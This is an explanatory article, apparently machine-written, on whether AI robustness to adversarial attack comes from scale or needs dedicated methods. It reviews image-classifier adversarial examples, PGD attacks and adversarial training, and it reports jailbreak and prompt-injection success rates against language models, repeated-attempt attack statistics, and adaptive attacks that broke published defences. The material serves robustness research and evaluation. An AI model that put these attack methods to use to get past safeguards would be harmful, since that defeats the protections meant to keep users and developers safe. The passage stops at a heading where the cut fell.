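# Will capable AI become robust through scale, or does robustness need dedicated research?

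## Worst-case reliability and the claims about scale

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct or safe answers when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Early research on the robustness of neural networks dealt mostly with image classifiers, which label pictures. Research now also covers language models such as Claude and GPT. Some researchers expect the failures to fade as systems grow larger and more capable, while others think they will continue until developers train and test against them directly.

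A system can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs chosen to make it fail. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and it labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then shifted the pixels of each test image by up to 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raised the network's error. Accuracy fell to 6.4%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits, although a person can still read most of the altered images. Much stronger systems have the same problem. The Go program KataGo plays above human level but still loses to opponents trained to find its weaknesses.

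### Average-case and worst-case risk

Write θ for the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), x for an input, y for its correct answer and L for the loss, a score that is high when the network is wrong. The average-case risk is the expected loss over inputs from the ordinary distribution:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\right]$$

For the worst case, let S be the set of changes δ that an attacker may make to an input. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average:

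$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\right]$$

To measure worst-case reliability, researchers find the most damaging permitted change to each input, then average the damage over inputs. The name "worst-case" is slightly misleading because it describes only the change, and the inputs themselves still come at random.

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the digit network has an average-case risk of 0.8% and a worst-case risk of at least 93.6%. The worst-case figure is a lower bound because the attack was a single step that took little compute, and a more thorough search could find more errors. The permitted changes normally include leaving the image alone, so worst-case risk can't be lower than average-case risk, but it can be far higher.

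Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Nobody can search all of S, the set of permitted changes, for a large network, so a robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues also trained a digit network on attacks against itself, a method known as adversarial training. It scored 95.6% against the one-step attack and 89.3% against the strongest attack they ran, which took a hundred steps from each of twenty random starting points. Both tests used the same network and permitted changes, and differed only in how thoroughly they searched.

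Ordinary testing rarely catches this kind of failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so the results will almost always be the same as for a system that never fails. These odds don't apply to an attacker who deliberately searches for the failure.

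### What a robustness score leaves open

S is one part of a threat model, which is the set of stated limits on an attack. Carlini and colleagues divide these limits into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the digit experiment, the attacker aimed for any wrong label, knew the whole network, and could shift each pixel by up to 0.3. A claim of robustness without such limits is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could paint a different digit. A critic who breaks a defence by going outside its threat model has learned something useful but has not refuted the original claim.

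The field arguably spent too long on small pixel changes because they are convenient to study. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) urged wider definitions of adversarial attacks. A malware author, for example, needs an altered file to get past the detector, whether or not it resembles a harmless one. Attacks on language models are even harder to define, because a person attempting a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse) can write anything. For this setting, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a threat model by what counts as success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

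The usual score for language models is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One method scored 89% by picking the most promising of 392 sampled answers to each request, while the other scored 31% with one answer per request. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of going wrong, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 answers will, so the comparison provides very little evidence about which method is better.

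An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate requests into a language with little training data. The mean success rate was 96.0% when a keyword matcher judged the answers and 2.7% when a language model graded them against written instructions. The list of requests can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in one set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts.

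### Why old attacks make a poor test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) roughly defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works, and within the threat model. This definition excludes the easiest test of a defence, which is to run older attacks against it.

Attacks are designed to beat the defences that exist at the time, so they may fail against a new defence that is still vulnerable. For example, many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. A defence can stall these attacks by scrambling the gradient, but the damaging images still exist, and an attacker who knows about the trick can find them another way, for instance by querying the model and observing its outputs. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because one working attack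 is enough to defeat a defence, so the defender has to show that none exists.

Published defences have a poor record against attacks designed specifically to break them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, bypassed thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried to test them with such attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so the result shows that the defences could be broken, but not that they could be broken with little computation. It is still a good reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate measured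 only with a fixed list of known attacks.

### A small failure rate and many attempts

Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in N tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, 39% in 100 and 99% in 1,000. The chance passes 50% at try 139. A safety score of 99.5% therefore offers almost no protection against an attacker who can automate repeated attempts.

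This calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but some requests may succeed easily and others almost never. In the most extreme case, one request in 200 always succeeds and the rest never do. The average success rate per try is still 0.5%, but repeating a request gains the attacker nothing.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the ground in between. They give each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large N the share of requests that an attacker breaks is then approximately

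$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With equal odds, the share of unbroken requests shrinks exponentially as tries accumulate. With uneven odds it shrinks only as a power of N, and slowly when α is small, because a small α means many requests with a success probability near zero. The table works this out for an average of 0.5% per try, with α and β in the middle column chosen for illustration.

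| Tries per request | Same odds for every request | Uneven odds (α = 0.1, β = 19.9) | One request in 200 always breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 16.6% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 32.7% | 0.5% |

Measurements on commercial models look like the middle column. They measure prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them against its user's wishes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The shortfall at a hundred attempts is what one would expect if some test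 scenarios were much harder to break than others.

The simple formula can underestimate how many requests will break. Feng and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded on each request over 100 tries, then applied the formula to each request separately using those rates. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, this predicted that 63.4% of requests would break within 1,000 tries, but 75.2% did. The calculation assigns a rate of zero to any request that survives 100 tries, though its real rate may be one in 500. Feng and colleagues' own method predicted 74.3% from the same 100 tries.

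In their data, an attack that adds a machine-learned string of text succeeded more often on a single try than one that randomly alters letters and capitals. By fifteen tries the random attack was ahead, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the learned string. Any ranking of attacks or models therefore holds only for a stated number of attempts.

All these calculations are for an attacker who repeats an attack without learning from it. A real attacker can study each refusal and improve the next try, which raises the chance of success. The developer can suspend an account after a few suspicious requests, which caps N.

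### Three claims about scale

People who say that scale will or won't solve robustness tend to be talking about either scale, capability or developer effort. Scale here means more parameters, training data or compute. Capability is what the resulting system can do, and developer effort is the work that goes specifically into making it hard to attack.

The strongest claim is that scale alone brings robustness. To test it, researchers could train a series of models that differ only in size, with no training against attacks, and run an adaptive attack with the same budget against each. The results would support the claim if worst-case risk fell steadily as the models grew, and would count against it if the risk stayed flat or fell only under weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks trained on ordinary images resisted one-step attacks better, especially when the permitted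 changes were small, but this is limited support because one-step attacks are weak.

A more modest claim is that scale makes ordinary safety training effective enough. On this view, a large model learns more from the same examples of refusing harmful requests because it better understands what they have in common. Researchers can test this by giving small and large models identical safety training and checking whether the large ones improve more. They also need to define "enough" as a number in advance, because otherwise almost any result could fit the claim. For example, to keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries below 5%, the success rate per try has to be about 0.005%, a hundred times lower than in the example above.

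The claim that robustness needs its own methods and its own evaluation conflicts with both. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", and Hendrycks and colleagues list it as a separate research problem. The claim about methods could be tested by comparing two models of equal scale and capability, only one of which was trained against attacks found by deliberate search. A gap in robustness that survives adaptive attack would support the claim, but if the gap vanished in larger models, that would count against it. The claim about evaluation is much harder to dispute, since random testing can't find a one-in-a-billion failure, whatever the model's size.

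These positions overlap more than the debate suggests. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks assigned the same label to everything, while larger ones learned to resist. The dedicated method worked only when the network was large enough. Their remark that "capacity is crucial for robustness" does not establish the boldest claim about scale, because the larger networks that resisted the strong attack had been trained against it. For networks trained only on ordinary images, they describe a gain from size only against one-step attacks.

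Results on commercial models are even harder to interpret, because scale, capability and effort usually change together. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports how often attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts on one benchmark. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the most capable variant, Sol, had the lowest rate at 20.0%, compared with 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two, but this was barely better than the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of any model tested, 2.0%, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than the company's Fable 5. Something besides general capability seems to affect these rates. Developer effort is the obvious candidate, but outsiders can't confirm that without parameter counts and safety budgets.

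The effect of work on robustness is easiest to isolate when the model stays fixed, because neither scale nor capability can then explain a difference in results. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 alone, and on 2.09% once Anthropic switched on its safeguards, the extra protections around the model.

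## The argument since 2013 that weakness to attack is a lack of capability

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely visible changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and the search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They named the altered images adversarial examples. They had expected a network that recognised objects well to tolerate tiny changes, because such changes can't turn one object into another.

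Random noise did far less harm than changes chosen to fool the networks. They still correctly labelled about half of a set of handwritten digits that noise had made hardly readable, whereas chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. These changes also carried over between networks. When enlarged somewhat, changes chosen to fool one network made another, trained on the other half of the data, mislabel 43% of digits, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same strength.

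These results were hard to reconcile with the networks' good test scores. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet one lies near almost every test image. Their measurements gave little sign that more accurate networks resist attack better. A digit classifier with a 20% error rate on test images took more than twice as much distortion to defeat as one with a 1.6% error rate. The less accurate classifier was probably harder to defeat because it had been trained with a heavy penalty on large weights, which makes a model's output change slowly as its input changes.

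### The argument and who held it

The capability-deficit argument treats these failures as a lack of understanding, which better models should cure. It has three steps:

1. A model fails on an adversarial example because it misunderstands the input.
2. People understand the same input and give the right answer.
3. A model that understood inputs as well as people do would also give the right answer.

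A claim about scale needs the further premise that bigger models understand better.

The first step of the argument appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which took failures under attack as a sign that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. The full argument is easier to find in its critics' writing. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI wrote that the safety community had often assumed robustness would arrive naturally as systems became more capable and general. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, reported that many people expected a classifier as capable as a human not to make "such a dumb mistake". Neither passage names anyone who held this view, so it is hard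 to tell how common it was.

FAR.AI's researchers attributed much of the vulnerability of current systems to "incompetence", and noted that even KataGo struggles with positions that require careful counting. They suggested that such systems may provide only "a facsimile of intelligence", and that truly intelligent ones, which might be decades away, would avoid many of these problems. They found this plausible but were deeply uncertain about it.

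This version can easily become circular. If any system that falls for a trick is by definition not truly intelligent, no result can count against the argument. Testing it requires measuring capability separately from robustness, for instance by a system's score on ordinary inputs.

### Errors in noise and too little data

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, expressed the first step of the argument mathematically. They traced adversarial examples to a more ordinary weakness, the errors classifiers make on randomly corrupted images.

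Suppose someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, and a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. If the classifier is linear, meaning that a flat boundary separates its labels, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the distance is 0.23. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, and a typical noisy copy of it lies 5.54 away from the original. A classifier that errs on 1% of these distant copies therefore has an error more than twenty times closer. Random noise spends almost all of its size in directions that don't matter, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one that does.

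Neural networks aren't linear, but most test images in the experiments lay close to the linear prediction. Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that applies to any classifier. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of noisy images (with μ below one half), at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

This supports the capability argument, because it implies that errors under attack result from ordinary errors. By the same formula, though, doubling the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.46 would require cutting the error rate in noise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. One network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images got 99.9% of its training images right but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. A network can also become more robust without doing better in noise. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks resisted small changes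 but got no better at classifying noisy images.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, attributed weakness to attack to a shortage of training data. In their simplest model, the two classes are overlapping round clouds of points with d coordinates. A single training example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by a small fixed amount, a learner needs √d times as many examples, give or take a logarithmic factor, whatever method it uses. They found a similar gap with real images. A network trained against attacks could fit its CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% when the images were unaltered.

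The case for scale looks strong in the model of two clouds, where averaging enough examples gives a robust classifier without any training against attacks. But the model makes the learner's task easier in one respect, because a typical coordinate carries a signal at least four times larger than the attacker's change.

### What size makes possible

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argued that robust networks have to be large. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a function f with p parameters, fitted to n examples of dimension d, they proved that, up to logarithmic factors,

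$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, which can't be predicted from the inputs, and ε is how far the function's training error falls below σ². Fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The proof starts from the fact that, in high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every input. One fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has at most about an $e^{-nd/L^2}$ chance of matching n noisy labels. A family with p parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ functions, so for any of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

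The theorem has three assumptions. The function must vary smoothly with its parameters, and none of the parameters can be enormous. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant on it, or from a mixture of such distributions. The labels must contain some noise.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real data in a discussion they called highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images. If these vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways, rather than in all 784 pixels, nd is between 10⁶ and 10⁷. This is roughly consistent with the networks of Mądry and colleagues, which became robust at somewhere between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶ parameters. For ImageNet, which has 1.4 × 10⁷ larger photographs, they estimated that at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters were needed. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹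 at the time. Bubeck and Sellke wrote that perhaps robust ImageNet models didn't exist yet simply because networks were too small.

That conclusion depends heavily on the effective dimension of ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke put this dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 values in each image. They also cited an estimate of about 40, though they doubted how well such estimates suit the theorem. With a dimension of 40, the requirement drops to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, which existing networks had already reached.

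A bigger problem for the capability argument is that the bound does not guarantee that larger networks will be robust. A hundredfold increase in parameters lowers the smallest possible Lipschitz constant tenfold, but ordinary training may leave the actual constant far above that minimum. The MNIST networks in the comparison had all been trained against attacks. The size requirement may also be less general than the name "universal law" implies. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) suggests that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough on general distributions.

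Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a bolder claim. Their subject is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. They bound the worst-case risk when an adversary may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ:

$$\mathcal{R}_\rho \le \mathcal{L}_0 + C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

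Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the risk without any shift, d is the dimension of the task, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. Capacity is measured by m, the width of each attention head, which is a component that relates parts of the prompt to one another. The shift that the model can safely withstand grows at least in proportion to √m, so making the heads four times as wide would double it. Because the bound is an upper limit on risk, it would show that capacity is enough for robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke's theorem can't do.

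The result is much narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers a single layer of simplified, linear attention on linear regression tasks with normally distributed coefficients. Even there, the paper seems to assume the benefit of capacity more than prove it. It attributes the factor √(d/m) to a lemma that doesn't contain m, and the appendix introduces the factor through "scaling assumptions".

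The same paper includes tests of 21 language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on prompts where some of the examples had the wrong label. With eight examples, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed above 70% accuracy until 44% of the labels were wrong, and one with 3 billion parameters did so until 59% were wrong. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one. A model that stays accurate when most of its examples are wrong is probably relying on what it learned in training, and the theorem describes a different mechanism.

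### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that the patterns in adversarial examples are useful for recognising ordinary images. If adversarial examples came from simple misunderstanding, those patterns should be useless. The researchers altered CIFAR-10 images slightly so that an ordinary network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then treated that label as correct. A picture of a dog, for example, might still look like a dog but be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures could still recognise ordinary ones.

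The new network got 63.3% of the ordinary pictures right when the wrong labels were random, where guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on their visible content would get ordinary pictures wrong. The network still got 43.7% right, compared with 95.3% for one trained on normal data. It must have learned from the tiny alterations, so the alterations contain patterns that also occur in real pictures and help to predict their labels.

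Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the first quantity below is positive, and robust if the second is positive as well:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta \in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\,\right]$$

Ordinary training favours any useful feature, robust or not. This would also explain why attacks carry over between networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile features.

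On this account the network has learned something true about the data that people can't see, so the first step of the capability argument fails. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" and conclude that developers will have to build human priorities into training explicitly. Ordinary training would not make a larger network drop a fragile feature that works.

Some attacks don't fit this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of network weights. Greater capability might well remove the bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that fragile features are as useful as natural ones, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

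Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that accuracy can even work against robustness. In their simple example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and each of d weak features is a random number whose mean is shifted towards the label by a small amount η. If η is 3/√d, the average of the weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the weak features' means, making their average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, whose value is always +1 or −1.

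In this example, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. The limit is 19% at 99% ordinary accuracy and 76% at 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More data can't raise the limit, because the limit comes from the distribution.

The difference between the two-cloud example of Schmidt and colleagues and the example of Tsipras and colleagues explains much of the disagreement. In the first, the signal is larger than the attacker's change, so a classifier becomes more robust as it learns the data better. In the second, most of the useful signal is smaller than the change, so the classifier becomes more fragile as it learns. Real images probably contain both sorts of signal.

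The conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't inevitable. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training, a form of training against attacks, removes the conflict in linear regression without noise. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one. A model may therefore need dedicated training to become robust even when robustness wouldn't reduce its accuracy.

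Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, came closest to testing the argument directly. They used an artificial visual task on which they could approximate unlimited training data. The network's remaining ordinary errors tended to lie near the true boundary between classes, on images that people also find harder. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they restricted the attacker to images that the task itself could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the rest resembled ordinary hard cases. Plentiful data seems to have constrained the network's behaviour mainly on the kind of images the task produces.

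### Whether people are robust

The second step of the argument relies on people as proof that robust understanding is possible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with images that strongly fooled a range of vision models. They adapted the models to imitate the first stages of human vision, then briefly showed people the images. The images influenced people's answers. The effect was much weaker than the complete failure Szegedy and colleagues found in networks, and the experiment doesn't show that people with more time would make the same mistakes.

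But the attackers couldn't compute gradients through a viewer's brain as they could through a model, so they had to attack models and hope that the effect would carry over to people. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is a black box.

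Outside vision, people are open to attacks such as fraud and phishing, even when they understand what the words mean. This matters for language models because jailbreaks often resemble confidence tricks more than pixel noise. A model as robust as a person could still be too easy to exploit, because an attacker can try thousands of variations on fresh copies of it, while a person would soon become suspicious.

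People are also a doubtful example of a classifier that is both robust and as accurate as possible. Tsipras and colleagues note that models outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

### What the argument predicts

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

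$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the error rate on ordinary inputs, and boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an attacker can alter to get a wrong label. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary digit classifier had a boundary error of at least 92.8%.

Greater capability, as ordinary tests measure it, reduces the natural error, which in this case was already tiny. The argument works only if the boundary error shrinks too. That depends on the third step, which assumes that a model that performs as well as people also relies on the same features people do. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are strong evidence that ordinary image classifiers don't rely on those features, and Bubeck and Sellke's theorem doesn't imply that larger networks are more likely to.

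If the third step is right, boundary error should fall along with natural error in models that have not been trained against attacks, even when the attacks are adaptive. The remaining errors should mostly be on inputs that people also find difficult. A system that outperforms people should not fail against tricks that an amateur can recognize. KataGo already contradicts this last prediction, since an amateur has beaten it repeatedly. But a defender of the argument can reply that a program which knows only Go lacks the general understanding that protects people.

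## Scaling adversarial training in image classifiers since 2018

If AI systems were vulnerable to attack only because they lacked capability, training them on more ordinary data should make them less vulnerable. Image classifiers are a good test of this because researchers have trained hundreds of them at different sizes and attacked them in the same way. In nearly all of this work, however, researchers also trained the classifiers against attacks, so the results mostly measure how much scale adds to a method designed for robustness.

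### How adversarial training works

Mądry and colleagues trained networks to minimise the worst-case risk ρ(θ). Finding the most damaging change to each image is the attacker's problem (the inner maximum), and choosing weights that keep the loss low anyway is the developer's (the outer minimum). Training alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the permitted changes.
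2. Work out which way to shift each pixel value to raise the network's loss, and shift it by a small fixed amount.
3. If any pixel value has moved further than the limit allows, pull it back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower its loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.

Researchers call the search in steps 2 and 3 projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each round computes

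$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π pulls the image back within the limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven rounds, moved each pixel value by 2 per round and allowed a total change of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging change, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images, and the peaks it reached were all about equally high. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients. Step 4 also lacks a full proof. Danskin's theorem would justify it if the loss varied smoothly and the search found the exact maximum, but neither condition holds for these networks. In practice, the loss under attack still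 fell steadily.

Adversarial training does little good if the attacks used in training are too weak. When the permitted changes to an image were large, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to recognise those particular attacks and had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that takes many steps. A CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks reached 45.8% accuracy under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

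Adversarial training also takes more compute than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured compute in forward passes, where one pass means running the network once on an image. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three passes, because working backwards through the network to update the weights takes about two. A ten-round attack adds roughly twenty, and the version of adversarial training they used took 27 in all, nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

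### The standard test

Most of this research uses the same threat model, in which the attacker knows the whole network and may shift each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of the 10,000 test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

For years, researchers usually measured this score for their own defences with PGD or a weaker attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. With a fixed step size, the search often stalls after a few rounds, so running it for longer helps little. The usual loss can also fail. When a network assigns one label a probability very close to 1, the gradient can become so small that the computer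 rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to search in. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces such extreme probabilities without changing any predicted label.

Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. Another looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the last uses random search without gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

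Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, on 49 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and another's from 31.4% to zero. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, and the most robust models in the comparison all used some form of adversarial training. AutoAttack's attacks are not tailored to each defence, and Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum test for new defences.

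### What more data and depth added

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran the comparison that separates scale from method most clearly. They added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and had an ordinary network guess the missing labels. Ordinary training on all of these images produced a network with 96.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training on the same images gave 89.7% and 62.5%. (AutoAttack later lowered the second figure to 59.5%.)

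This is strong evidence that scale alone does not bring robustness, at least for this threat model and amount of data. But the extra images helped a lot once the training targeted the attack. The best comparable method without them had reached 55.4% accuracy under attack.

The labels on the extra images hardly mattered. In a similar experiment on photographs of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones raised robust accuracy by at most one point. Robustness requires a network to give the same answer for every small variation of an image, and it can learn this without correct labels. Carmon and colleagues also proved that, for the two overlapping clouds of Schmidt and colleagues, the extra examples a robust classifier needs can all be unlabelled.

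Four years later, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the extra photographs with images from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, trained only on CIFAR-10. Their largest network reached 65.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with 1 million generated images, 67.9% with 5 million and 70.7% with 50 million. They also trained for longer when they had more images, so the additional data may not explain all of the improvement.

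Better generated images can greatly reduce the number needed for training. A smaller network trained on 1 million images from the newer generator scored 63.35%, almost exactly what the same design had scored with 100 million images from an older generator. Scores remained much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, Wang and colleagues' best network scored 42.7%, although this was eight points above the previous best without extra photographs.

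Deeper networks help too. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) tested this on ImageNet, with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 2.4 points, but raised the accuracy of ordinary networks on ordinary images by only 0.5 points. Robustness was still rising at 638 layers. This suggests that attacked images are harder to fit than ordinary ones, so networks that seem large enough for ordinary images are still too small for attacked ones.

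Even so, the details of training mattered far more than depth. Xie and Yuille raised the robust accuracy of a 152-layer network from 20.9% to 39.2% by removing the unaltered images from its training batches. These scores aren't comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores, because the attacker had to make the network output a specific label chosen at random from a thousand, which is harder than causing just any error.

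### Two attempts at a scaling law

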